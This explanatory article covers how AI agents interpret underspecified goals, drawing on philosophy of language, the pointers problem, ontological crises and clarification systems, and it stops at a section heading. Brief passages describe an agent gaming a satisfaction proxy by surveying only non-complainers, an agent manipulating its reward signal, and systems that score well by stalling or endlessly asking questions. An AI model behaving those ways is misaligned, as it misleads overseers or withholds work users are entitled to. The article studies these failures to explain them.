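# How AI agents settle what an underspecified goal means, and when they end up pursuing the wrong one

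## What an underspecified goal is

An underspecified goal is a stated goal that can be read in more than one way, even given the available context, when the different readings call for different actions. "Book me a flight to London on Friday" leaves open the airport, the hour, the price limit and whether the traveller has to arrive in time for lunch. A human travel agent who knows the customer fills in most of this without noticing. An AI system given the same request also has to fill in missing details to book a ticket, and whatever it fills in becomes part of the goal it then works towards.

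Linguists and philosophers of language have long asked how listeners get from a few words to a full meaning. The question became practical for AI when companies began connecting language models, programs that predict and produce text, to tools that send money, change files and run code. A misreading that usually wastes a minute of somebody's time in a chatbot can destroy data when the system has write access.

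A folder holds two old backups, A and B, and B is labeled "archive". The owner types "Delete the old backup". The phrase "the old backup" fits either file, so the instruction has two candidate readings, or complete ways of filling the gap: delete A, or delete B. The label may be a clue, but not an obvious one, because people write "archive" both on things they want to keep and on things they have finished with. The owner presumably has one of the files in mind. That file is the referent of "the old backup", and deleting it while leaving the other alone is the intended goal, which is what the person wanted done, including the part left unsaid. The goal the agent actually pursues is its working goal, which may or may not match the intended goal.

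### Agents, goals and optimisation

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to bring about a result. Today's language-model agents act in a loop, which *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes for software work. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to another program, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the turn is over. That surrounding software is called the harness. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes it as the ordinary code around a model that determines when and how the model is used and controls its access to tools. Two agents with the same model can therefore treat the same instruction differently, for example if one harness stops before every deletion to show the owner the command and the other runs every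 command immediately.

A goal is a state of affairs that the agent acts to bring about. Theorists usually represent goals with numbers. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for better. A reward function scores what the system does during training, and the training procedure strengthens whatever scores well. Optimisation is the search for the action with the highest expected number. The search takes the function as given and does not test whether it is the right one. An optimiser will delete A if its function ranks "A gone, B kept" highest, and will delete B just as competently if the letters are swapped.

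An agent that is unsure which reading is right can spread its belief over several of them and revise it as evidence comes in. The rule for revising is Bayes' rule:

P(reading | evidence) = P(evidence | reading) × P(reading) / P(evidence)

The more likely a reading makes the evidence, compared with other readings, the more probability it gains. Suppose half of a travel agent's London customers want Heathrow and half want City Airport. A customer mentions a meeting in the financial district, which customers who want City are three times as likely to do as those who want Heathrow. The odds that this customer wants City rise from even to 3 to 1, so the probability rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The revised probabilities are called the posterior.

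### Ambiguity, vagueness and plain error

In everyday speech, people call almost anything unclear "ambiguous". Philosophers of language use the word more narrowly, for one wording with several meanings, such as "bat", which can mean the animal or the piece of sports equipment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) contrasts this with a speaker who has sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto and announces a visit to "one of my sisters". Every word has a clear meaning, but the listener cannot tell which city the speaker is going to. "I ordered filet mignon" similarly leaves open whether the meat should come cooked or raw, though a customer would expect it cooked in a restaurant and raw at a butcher's.

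"Delete the old backup" is underspecified, like the examples of the sisters and the steak. "Archive the old backup" is also ambiguous, because "archive" can mean to compress a file or to move it into long-term storage.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, which is a property of the language, from underspecification, which arises between a request and its context. The same request can therefore be underspecified in one context and complete in another. If B were not in the folder, the owner's four-word request would be complete. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) treats underspecification as the wider class, which includes every ambiguous sentence, because choosing between the sentence's meanings always requires information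 from outside it. This is right for a sentence on its own, but an agent always receives an instruction in a context. If that context already rules out all but one meaning of an ambiguous instruction, the agent has nothing to resolve.

Vagueness is the lack of a sharp boundary. Égré (2026), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains it through borderline cases, such as a man of 180 cm who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. The possible precise meanings of a vague word are close together (taller than 185 cm, taller than 186 cm), while the two senses of an ambiguous word like "bat" are unrelated. "Old" is vague, and a teenager and a fifty-year-old will draw its boundary in different places. If the folder held one backup from three years ago and another from five weeks ago, the owner and the agent might well disagree about whether the second was old. In the actual example,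 both backups are plainly old, so a sharper definition of the word would not help.

Vague words still carry information. Learning that somebody is tall doesn't rule out any height, but it makes greater heights more likely. An agent can interpret "old" in the same way.

Underspecification differs from plain error, in which an instruction has one sensible reading and the system misses it. In Schneier and Raghavan's example, a user asks for third-quarter figures and gets the second quarter's. In an example from She and colleagues, the user wants to request $30 from Daniel and the agent sends him $30. In another of their examples, the instruction is underspecified: the user tells the agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays the user's overdue tickets. "Handle" could also have meant rejecting the request, passing it on to the user or asking what to do. Goal misgeneralisation, in which a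 system trained with correct feedback competently pursues a different goal in new situations, can occur even when the instruction has no gap.

A gap also doesn't mean that the speaker has made a mistake. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications? (2026)* makes this point about protocol specifications, which define how communication equipment should handle messages. Each statement in a specification can be correct even though the specification as a whole doesn't say what to do in a situation that its own rules allow, or can be read in incompatible ways about it.

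*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewrites each of 48 computer tasks with information blurred or left out, and sorts the gaps by whether they concern the goal (what result to produce), the context (which inputs and sources to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do). For example, one task asks for the exact number of lines in a file. The blurred version asks for a suitable summary instead, and another version names the file but doesn't say what to produce. A rewritten scheduling task leaves out a ban on accessing protected material. A missing constraint like this is the hardest gap to notice, because the request still looks complete even though the user would object if the agent went through the protected files.

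*LHAW (2026)*, a method for removing information from long tasks in a controlled way, uses "underspecification" more narrowly, only for requests that an agent cannot fulfil without acquiring the missing information. It classes requests with several valid interpretations, each leading to a complete answer, as semantic ambiguity, which would include the two backups. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to any omission of an essential requirement that leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. These differences in definition alone can lead to different figures for how often agents cope with "underspecified" tasks.

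### Why people leave things out

People leave requests underspecified mostly because it works. Wildenburg and colleagues cite research holding that underspecification makes language efficient, because speaking takes more effort than inferring, so the speaker can be brief and let the listener supply the rest. Schneier and Raghavan give the example of asking a friend for coffee. The friend brings a cup of it, not a bag of raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger, though the request ruled out neither.

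Language models also meet many requirements that a prompt leaves out. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice, writing product descriptions) and checked how often models met the ones that the prompt did not mention. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as a warning about the weather where it matters. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the levels have probably risen since. But the pattern makes sense, because a model's defaults cover what nearly everyone wants and are weaker on what matters only in some cases. The defaults also change between versions of the same model. When a developer moved to a newer version, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost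 twice the share for stated ones.

The best-known argument against trying to fix an underspecified goal by stating everything is an exchange in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (Winograd and Flores, 1986). One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first looks, finds none and asks where it is. The second replies that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

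The answer is true but useless. One could reword the question to ask for drinkable water, or for water in a container, but the right wording depends on why the person is asking. *Purpose of meaning*, by David Chapman on the website Meaningness, moves the exchange to a biochemistry laboratory, where the asker wants to store a substance that traces of moisture will spoil. This asker needs to know about the eggplant, and a question restricted to drinking water would miss it. Winograd and Flores conclude that an appropriate answer has to be relevant to the asker's background and purpose. That background can't be written down in full, because any description of it would use more words, each with a background of its own.

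John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defended the formal approach that the book attacks. But McCarthy (1986) especially liked the refrigerator question and granted that some of the book's examples were a problem for existing formalisations. He suggested extending the logic, perhaps with a formal treatment of contexts. Hirst (1997), in *Context as a Spurious Concept*, thought the later versions of that project were misguided for natural language, because almost anything can serve as context, and speaker and listener both have some freedom in choosing what to draw on. Whoever is right about the logic, McCarthy's remedy puts the missing knowledge into the listener's reasoning rather than into a longer question.

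People also often do not know what they have left out of a request. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent that searches the literature and writes reports. In 203 conversations, the researcher reworded the question after seeing an answer, and in 176 of those the final wording contained information that the first had lacked. Most often this was the scope of the question, such as a period or a population (45% of the 176), followed by the proper technical term (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%). Because the sample includes only conversations with a rewording, it does not show how common such gaps are in general. It does show that people found out what they wanted by seeing an answer that was not it, and more care over the first wording would not have replaced that step.

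Requirements in a long list can conflict, and the models that Yang and colleagues tested followed each one less well as the list grew, with performance falling by as much as 19%. Newer models handle longer lists better, but the requirements can still conflict. Even experts with a formal notation and plenty of time leave gaps. The protocol documents define message formats so generally that an enormous number of combinations are valid, and the prose explaining how to handle them cannot cover every one.

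### From stated goal to working goal

Before an agent can optimise a goal, it has to turn the stated goal into a working goal, a step called goal resolution. This can be explicit, as when an agent lists the possible readings and weighs them, or implicit. For example, a delete command needs a file name, so an agent resolves the goal when it writes "B" into the command, even if it never considered A. Commitment means acting as if one candidate reading were certain and dropping the others.

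An agent in front of the two backups can respond in five ways:

- Guess silently. It deletes one backup and reports that the job is done.
- Guess and say so. It deletes A and adds that it took "the old backup" to mean the one without the archive label. The owner can now spot a wrong guess, which is of limited comfort if nothing can bring the file back.
- Inspect the surroundings. It looks at dates, contents, earlier messages or a note on what the owner keeps and for how long. This may settle the matter, or turn up two files of the same age and no note.
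- Ask which backup the owner means.
- Hold back. It leaves both files alone and reports that it has done so.

An agent can combine these, and a sensible assistant would often look first and ask afterwards. Researchers classify them differently. Ji and colleagues, who study agents that damage the wrong thing, split inaction into clarification, refusal and deferment. Work on chatbots adds hedging, which *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation (2025)* lists among the common responses to underspecified questions. A chatbot can hedge by answering two readings of a question in one reply, but an agent deciding whether to delete something has no equivalent option.

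The harness partly determines which responses are available to an agent. If an agent runs overnight with nobody to reply, asking a question has the same effect as holding back until morning. An agent without permission to read the rest of the disk cannot inspect much.

She and colleagues recommend that an agent facing an underspecified request seek clarification or defer when necessary, rather than choose an interpretation arbitrarily. As a general policy this has a drawback, because almost every request is underspecified in some respect. Schneier and Raghavan warn that a system could earn a perfect score for respecting its user's intentions by stalling, refusing or asking endless questions, without ever doing the job. The usual tests of agents have the opposite flaw, because they count only finished tasks. An agent that stops to ask which backup to delete has not finished its task, so it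 scores lower for asking.

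## How a goal description picks out an object, a state or an outcome

The owner of the two backups did not say which object to delete. An instruction can also leave open what state counts as done, or why the person wants that state.

A goal description can leave unclear which object it refers to. For example, a user with two laptops might tell an agent to wipe "the old one". One laptop was made in 2019, but the user bought it second-hand last year. The other was made in 2021, and the user has owned it since then. "The old one" is the 2019 laptop if "old" refers to the laptop's age, and the 2021 laptop if it refers to how long the user has owned it.

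"Clean the customer list" has a clear object if the company keeps only one customer list, but it doesn't specify what state the list should end up in. The agent could merge duplicate entries, put every phone number into the same format, or delete everyone who hasn't bought anything for five years. People would call any of the resulting lists "clean", but the last would be missing customers.

"Get me coffee" leaves open the outcome, meaning what the coffee is for. An agent may know what to buy and which desk to put it on, but not what to do if the café is closed. Someone who wants to stay awake would accept a cola, but someone whose visitor has asked for coffee would rather the agent tried another café.

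An agent that knows the intended outcome can often work out what state the object should be in. If a customer list is for a mailing, duplicates matter because nobody should get the letter twice, but the format of the phone numbers doesn't matter. Inferring the outcome from the state is harder, since a list without duplicates could serve many purposes.

### Descriptions and what speakers mean by them

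"The old one" is a definite description, a phrase that implies exactly one thing fits it. In *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, Donnellan (1966) argued that people use such phrases in two ways, and that searching for whatever fits is the right way to find the referent in only one of them.

In the attributive use of a description, the speaker means whoever or whatever fits it. People who find Smith brutally murdered, and don't know who did it, might exclaim "Smith's murderer is insane". In the referential use, the speaker has a particular thing in mind and uses the description to draw attention to it. If Jones is on trial for the murder and behaving oddly in court, an onlooker might say the same sentence about him. If Smith actually killed himself, the people who found the body were talking about nobody, but the onlooker was still talking about Jones.

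Donnellan also applied the distinction to orders. A listener can obey "Bring me the book on the table" even when no book is on the table, if the speaker has a certain book in mind and it is lying beside the table. But suppose the speaker has just heard that somebody put a book on an antique table where nothing should stand. If no book is on that table, nobody can obey the order, because no other book could be the one the speaker meant.

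An instruction to an agent can be read in both ways. Suppose a user writes, "Send the sales report to the head of sales every Monday," while Maria holds the post, and in June she moves to another department. On the attributive reading, the report should now go to her successor. If the user had Maria in mind and used her title for convenience, it should still go to her. Before June, the agent should do the same thing on both readings, so months of correct deliveries are no evidence of which one it has adopted. The wording doesn't settle this either because, as Donnellan pointed out, a sentence alone does not show which use the speaker is making of it. Knowing that the user believes Maria is the head of sales doesn't help, since a speaker can believe this and still mean whoever has the job.

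Kripke (1977), in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference*, doubted that cases like these show anything about what descriptions mean. He distinguished the semantic referent, which the words pick out under the conventions of the language, from the speaker's referent, which the speaker wants to talk about and believes the words fit. In his example, two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." Both speakers are in some sense talking about Smith, but the name "Jones" still refers to Jones, and nobody would conclude that it has a second meaning on which it names Smith.

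This distinction extends the one between what words mean and what a speaker means by them. The lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan* discuss an example in which one burglar tells another that the cops are around the corner. The speaker means that it is time to run, though the words only state where the police are.

Kripke described his conclusions as methodological. The paper's main test is a thought experiment about a community whose language, by stipulation, has only the attributive meaning for descriptions. Members of this community would still mistake one person for another and use descriptions to talk about people who don't fit them. Such uses in English therefore can't prove that English descriptions have two meanings.

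For an agent, the worst case is a description that fits one object when the speaker means another. The owner of the backups writes, "Delete the backup labeled 'archive'." Only B has that label, so the description is unambiguous and B is its semantic referent. But the owner misremembers and believes the label is on A, which makes A the speaker's referent. When a description fits nothing, as with the missing book, the search fails and somebody notices. Here the search succeeds, so an agent that follows the words deletes the wrong backup with no sign of trouble.

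The owner intends to delete whatever has the label and also to delete A, wrongly believing that these are the same backup. Leth (2020), in *Speaker's Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction*, argues that hearers are always concerned with what the speaker is referring to, and that semantic reference has no role of its own in conversation. This view fits the purpose of an assistant, since the owner wants A gone even though B matches the wording. However, the agent cannot observe what the owner has in mind. It has to infer this from the wording, the folder, anything else the owner has written, and the likely reasons for choosing those words. If the owner mentioned earlier that the unwanted backup came from a laptop since sold, and the files in A came from that laptop, the agent has a reason to doubt the label. Without such a clue, the agent would reasonably but wrongly choose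 B.

### When the person and the machine divide up the world differently

These cases assume that speaker and listener agree on the possible referents, such as two files or two people. The philosopher W. V. Quine questioned that assumption in 1960. In his example, a linguist is learning an unknown language with no interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could instead refer to brief stages of a rabbit's life, or to parts of a rabbit still attached to it, and the speaker would say it on exactly the same occasions.

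Pointing to a rabbit does not settle whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits, rabbit stages or rabbit parts, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to the other two. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first have to know which native expression means "the same". The linguist can keep any translation of "gavagai" by adjusting the translation of that expression. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, describes this as an argument that there can be no fact of the matter about reference.

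The strongest form of the argument makes little difference to an agent, because one told to catch the gavagai will catch the same animal under every translation. Readings that never call for different actions don't make a goal underspecified. A weaker form matters a great deal. Suppose a user drags three photographs into a folder named "keep" and tells the agent to continue in the same way. The photographs may all show the user's children, be in focus, and date from last summer. Each of these concepts fits the examples equally well, but the agent would keep different photographs depending on which one it used.

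People's goals are mostly about things they infer rather than observe. A manager who tells an agent to keep customers satisfied cares about a state of mind that the manager never sees. Statisticians call this a latent variable, meaning a quantity in a person's model of the world that the person estimates from evidence. The agent has a model too, perhaps built from ratings, refunds and cancellations. This leads to what alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, call the pointers problem: how to determine which variables in the world, or in the agent's model, correspond to the variables in the person's model that the goal is about, and what "correspond" means here.

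The manager wants customers to actually be satisfied, including the ones who never answer a survey. An agent that instead aims to raise the manager's estimate of satisfaction could do well by sending surveys only to people who have not complained.

A user's concept might also match nothing. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the copies of a photograph and keep the original. Some storage systems save space by storing the data of identical files only once, under several names. In such a system, all the names point to the same data, and nothing on the disk corresponds to the user's idea of which file is the original.

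If the agent plans with the user's model, it will be wrong about what its commands do, but the goal is undefined in the agent's own, more accurate model. No general formula for translating between models can fully solve this, because the user may have preferences about the translation. After learning how the disk works, the user might ask the agent to keep whichever name appears in the family album, or might lose interest because they only wanted to free up space.

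### Carrying a goal over to a new model

A machine can meet the same problem on its own when it learns that its model of the world was wrong. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The agent's ontology is its model of its environment, including the kinds of things the environment contains. If a utility function assigns numbers to states in that model, it may no longer be well defined after the agent replaces the model. In de Blanc's example, an agent that has learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers specified through the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not fundamental and may not appear in the model at all.

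De Blanc rejects defining the goal over the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, as a way around this problem. These inputs stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. But designers care about changes in the world, and the agent might learn to manipulate a reward signal, which is only a proxy for those changes.

De Blanc's alternative is to build a map from the new model back to the old one. For each new state s′, the map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state s. The new utility is then the average of the old ones, weighted by these probabilities:

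U_new(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) × U_old(s), summed over the old states s

To find φ, a program searches for a pair of maps, φ and one in the opposite direction, that minimizes the total discrepancy between the two models' predictions. To measure the discrepancy, it translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts what an action will do there, translates the result back and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in reverse, and also compares what the two models predict the agent's sensors will show.

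De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It first believes that the corridor has four squares, then learns that it has five. In the best of ten runs, the map matched the two ends and the squares next to them with their old counterparts, and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old inner squares. The translated goal gave utility 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, as most people would expect.

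Suppose instead that the agent's goal had been to stand on the third square from the left. In the old corridor, this was also the second square from the right, but in the new one these are different squares. De Blanc's map gives utility 1 to the second from the right and only 0.496 to the third from the left. The original goal had two readings that were equivalent in the old model, and the map favors one of them based only on the structure of the corridor. The designer may have picked the square because it was under a window, but the structure contains no information about that.

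De Blanc presented the method as ad hoc and as a starting point for work on the subject. It works only for models with a finite number of states, assumes that the sensors and possible actions stay the same, and requires too much computation for large models.

Milder versions of the crisis occur in ordinary software. An agent that has decided to delete A may discover that the two backups are not separate copies, because A holds all the data and B holds only the changes made since. The owner thought either one could be deleted, but B cannot restore anything without A.

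### Does training on human language solve this?

One reply to the pointers problem is that it troubled people mainly when they imagined programmers writing goals by hand. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, which uses words like "original", "satisfied" and "backup" in many contexts. It already has concepts close to the human ones, so a person can pick them out by using the English words. The everyday behaviour of current models supports this. When someone asks a robot running on such a model to pass the butter, it reaches for the butter on the table without needing a mathematical definition of butter.

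The reply is largely right for common concepts. It is less convincing for the original photograph, where the machine can understand the word perfectly and still find nothing on the disk that it applies to. Two parties can also use a word the same way in conversation but disagree about whether it applies in an unusual case. A synchronised folder counts as a backup for many purposes, but not for an owner who wants protection against accidental deletion, since a deletion spreads to every copy.

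The main reply is that finding a concept in a system does not make the system pursue it. Suppose a company trains a system to write reports that readers rate highly. The system may have an excellent concept of accuracy and use it to predict which errors readers will overlook. Its designers would still have to tie the training reward to that concept, and to do so they would need to know how the system represents it or have some other reliable way to refer to it. Some researchers would treat this as a separate problem of motivation and reserve the term "pointers problem" for matching concepts, but whatever the label, matching concepts leaves this task undone. The issue is part of a wider dispute over understanding and motivation.

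### How a language-model agent fixes the referent

A language model writes its output one piece at a time, choosing each according to probabilities that depend on all the text before it. To act, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives values for its arguments, such as a file path or an e-mail address. Many models write out some reasoning first, but the harness usually runs the call even if the model didn't consider another interpretation of the goal in that reasoning.

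The model therefore often settles what a goal means only when it fills in the argument of a tool call. Suppose it assigns a probability of 60% to the path of file A and 40% to the path of file B. A call to delete one file takes only one path, so the harness receives A's path with no indication that the model was unsure. That path then becomes part of the text the model reads at its next step, alongside everything the owner wrote.

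In programming, binding means attaching a name to a particular value, and when this happens can change what an instruction means. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the head of sales every Monday, and the scheduling tool accepts only an e-mail address. The agent looks up the head of sales, Maria, and enters her address. If the user meant whoever holds the post, the agent has turned an attributive description into a referential one, and Maria will keep receiving the report after she moves to another department. A scheduled task that looked up the head of sales every Monday would avoid this.

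The agent settles which state the goal means partly by its choice of tool, such as deleting a file or moving it to the trash, and partly by when it stops and reports that it has finished. The intended outcome may never appear in a tool call. For example, an agent places the same coffee order whether the coffee is for a tired employee or a visitor.

Some older dialogue systems explicitly worked out which object a description meant. *Collaborating on Referring Expressions* (Heeman and Hirst, 1995) models a description as a plan for getting the hearer to identify an object. Each part of the description narrows the objects the speaker could mean, and the plan is valid only if exactly one remains. When the hearer's program cannot satisfy one of the plan's conditions, it marks the part that failed, and the two sides can then expand or replace the description. Heeman and Hirst took these moves from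 experiments in which people described abstract tangram figures to each other. One participant described a figure as a man reading, with his book held to the left. The partner asked whether he was "kind of standing up", and the two agreed on the longer description.

Such a program would find that two objects still match "the old backup" and treat the description as inadequate. But Heeman and Hirst's system took hand-coded representations as input, while a language model can take ordinary sentences.

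Suresh Babu and Shukla (2026), in *GIST-CMTF*, add an explicit step before a language model. They build on causal minimal tool filtering (CMTF), which describes each tool by its preconditions (what must hold before the tool can run) and its effects (what holds afterwards). Given a goal state, the software finds a sequence of tools that reaches it and shows the model only the next one. This keeps the model from picking an irrelevant tool, but it assumes that the software already has the right goal. "Handle my dentist appointment" could mean to find the appointment, summarise it, reschedule it or cancel it. If the software wrongly chooses cancelling, it will lead the model through every step of the cancellation. Suresh Babu and Shukla call this wrong-goal execution and distinguish it from choosing the wrong tool for a known goal.

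Their system first produces a list of candidate goal states, each with a confidence score. In the simplest version it asks the user if

p₁ < τ or p₁ − p₂ < δ

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest scores and τ and δ are thresholds that the designer sets. With τ at 0.6 and δ at 0.2, for example, scores of 0.65 for rescheduling and 0.30 for cancelling would let the agent go ahead, and scores of 0.50 and 0.45 would trigger a question. The system can also take account of missing details, vague verbs such as "handle", and whether the action would send, share or delete something.

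Asking the user a clarifying question is treated like any other tool, with the precondition that the goal is ambiguous and the effect that it becomes specified. A similar action identifies a missing entity, such as an unnamed recipient. Until the user answers, the model isn't given the tool for cancelling appointments, so it cannot cancel one on a guess. In an ordinary agent, asking is one option among all the available tools.

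Suresh Babu and Shukla ran 120 tasks on seven models. On the 40 tasks with ambiguous goals, a version of the system that always acted on its highest-ranked goal succeeded 52.9% of the time and carried out the wrong goal 46.8% of the time. With the check for ambiguity, success rose to 97.5% and wrong-goal execution fell to 2.1%, but the system asked an unnecessary question in 16.8% of runs with clear requests.

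Agents that could see all 32 tools succeeded in 53.5% of runs across all the tasks, but results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model in that condition, succeeded in 97.5% of runs with all the tools visible and 100% with the full system. Its success rate fell to 88.3% when the software inferred a goal and acted on it without checking. So an explicit goal made a capable model do worse unless the system could also recognise when it was unsure of that goal. Weaker models gained from an inferred goal even without the check. Amazon's Nova Pro succeeded in 30.8% of runs with all the tools visible, 80.0% with an unchecked goal and 97.5% with the check.

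The test conditions favoured the method because the tools were simulated, the intended goal came from a prepared set of candidates, and a question reliably produced the missing information. Real users may give unclear answers. Somebody also has to write the vocabulary of goal states, which brings back the pointers problem on a small scale. A symbol meaning "event deleted" doesn't record which event, so the system needs a separate check to detect when two appointments fit the description. And if the vocabulary has symbols for archiving, deleting and answering an email but none for forwarding it to a colleague, the system cannot include forwarding among the possible goals.

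## Literal and pragmatic readings of an instruction

A list of candidate readings helps an agent only if the agent can tell which ones are likely. The evidence includes the words of the instruction and the speaker's choice of these words over others. A literal reading relies only on what the words conventionally mean, while a pragmatic reading also relies on the context and the speaker's reasons for choosing those words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of someone who asks, "Could you close the door?" Literally, this is a question about whether the hearer can close the door, and "yes" would answer it, but most hearers close the door instead.

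### What speakers say and what they imply

The standard account of how hearers get from the literal meaning of words to what a speaker means comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) distinguishes what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker "implicates", or conveys without saying. For example, someone asked how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank might reply that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker has suggested that the friend may be dishonest without saying so.

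Listeners infer more than the words state because they assume the speaker is cooperating. Grice's cooperative principle is roughly that people should contribute what the shared purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Its more specific maxims are that speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, avoid saying what they believe to be false or have no evidence for, be relevant, and be clear and brief. A listener works out an implicature by asking what the speaker must be thinking if the words are to fit these maxims. For example, someone tells a motorist who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The remark would be irrelevant if the speaker thought the garage was closed, so the motorist infers that it may be open.

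Grice stated his maxims for exchanging information, but thought they should also cover directing what other people do. In his example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

What a speaker leaves out can also be informative. In another of Grice's examples, two people are planning a trip through France, and one asks where a friend he hopes to visit lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France", which is less than he needs and suggests that the person answering doesn't know the town. An agent can reason the same way about a gap in an instruction. A customer who asks for a Friday flight without giving a time may not care about the time, or may assume that the agent knows it. Grice accepted that several explanations can fit, and that what the speaker has implied is then indeterminate.

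A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, but can't do the same with conventional meaning. *On explicatures, cancellability and cancellation* (Walczak, 2016) illustrates this with the garage example. A speaker can cancel the implicature explicitly by adding "But it's closed". The context can also cancel it, for example if the listener only wants to know where the garages are. Similarly, an owner who types "Delete the old backup" might seem to mean A, since B has a label the owner could easily have used. The owner can still add "I mean the archive" without contradiction, but adding "but don't delete any backups" would contradict the instruction. An agent therefore has reason to be less sure of what it infers from an instruction than of what the words conventionally mean.

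The literal reading is often incomplete. Grice pointed out that a listener who hears "He is in the grip of a vice" must know who "he" is, and whether the vice is a tool or a bad habit, to know fully what the speaker has said. Likewise, when two files fit the words "the old backup", an agent that goes only by those words has to choose between them arbitrarily, such as by their order in the folder.

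### The Rational Speech Acts model

Grice's maxims explain implicatures after the fact but give no probabilities. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, replaced them with a calculation that became the Rational Speech Acts model. The model has a listener who takes words literally, a speaker who chooses words with that listener in mind, and a second listener who reasons about the speaker.

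The literal listener rules out every referent that the words don't fit and treats the rest as equally likely. If an utterance u fits n objects, then for each referent r among them

P_lit(r | u) = 1/n

and the probability of any other object is 0.

The speaker wants this listener to become confident of the right referent, and prefers not to spend much effort. The utility of saying u when r is the referent is therefore

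U(u; r) = log P_lit(r | u) − cost(u)

and the speaker chooses utterances with probabilities

P_S(u | r) ∝ exp(α × U(u; r))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. α measures the speaker's rationality, and a higher α means the speaker picks the best available words more reliably.

The pragmatic listener hears u and applies Bayes' rule, using the speaker's choices as the likelihood and P(r) as the probability of each referent before anyone spoke:

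P_L(r | u) ∝ P_S(u | r) × P(r)

Suppose the owner of the two backups could say either "the old backup", which fits A and B, or "the archive", which fits only B. The owner is equally likely to want either file deleted, neither phrase carries a penalty for effort, and α is 1.

- The literal listener who hears "the old backup" gives each file a probability of 1/2. On hearing "the archive", this listener is certain of B.
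- A speaker who means A has only one description that fits, so the probability of saying "the old backup" is 1. For a speaker who means B, the two descriptions have weights of 1/2 and 1, which scale to 1/3 for "the old backup" and 2/3 for "the archive".
- The pragmatic listener who hears "the old backup" gives A a probability of (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 3/4.

The words fit both files equally well, so the shift from 1/2 to 3/4 comes entirely from what the owner did not say. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) uses an example with the same structure. One face has glasses, another has glasses and a hat, and a third has neither. When a speaker says "my friend has glasses", people tend to pick the face with only glasses, because a speaker whose friend had the hat could have mentioned it.

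The answer of 3/4 depends heavily on the assumptions. If this owner deletes archives three times as often as other backups, the prior odds of 3 to 1 for B cancel the odds of 3 to 1 for A from the wording, and the listener is back at 1/2. The other phrases the owner could have used matter as much. If the owner could also have said "the unlabeled backup", which fits only A, an owner who means A would say "the old backup" only a third of the time. An owner who means B says it equally often, so the phrase would be no evidence for either file.

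The calculation also assumes that the owner remembers the label. An owner who has forgotten it would say "the old backup" for either file. If the agent thinks the owner is as likely to have forgotten the label as to remember it, the probability that an owner who means B would say "the old backup" rises from 1/3 to 2/3, and the probability that the owner means A falls to 3/5. Whether the agent should delete a file at any of these probabilities depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

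Frank and Goodman tested the model on sets of three objects that differed in two features, such as colour and shape. They asked 206 people to bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object, and 263 others to bet on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". A third group bet on the object knowing only that the speaker had used an unknown word. Their bets showed which objects stood out regardless of the word, and supplied the model's prior probabilities. The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. For listeners, the correlation was still 0.87 without the cases in which the model predicted a bet of exactly 0 or 100.

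These are averages over many people choosing between a few simple descriptions, so they don't show that any individual did the calculation. People also seem to stop at about this depth of reasoning. According to Goodman and Frank, participants mostly performed at chance in games that required further rounds of reasoning about each other, though one later experiment found signs of deeper reasoning in roughly 15% of participants.

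### Instructions as parts of a plan

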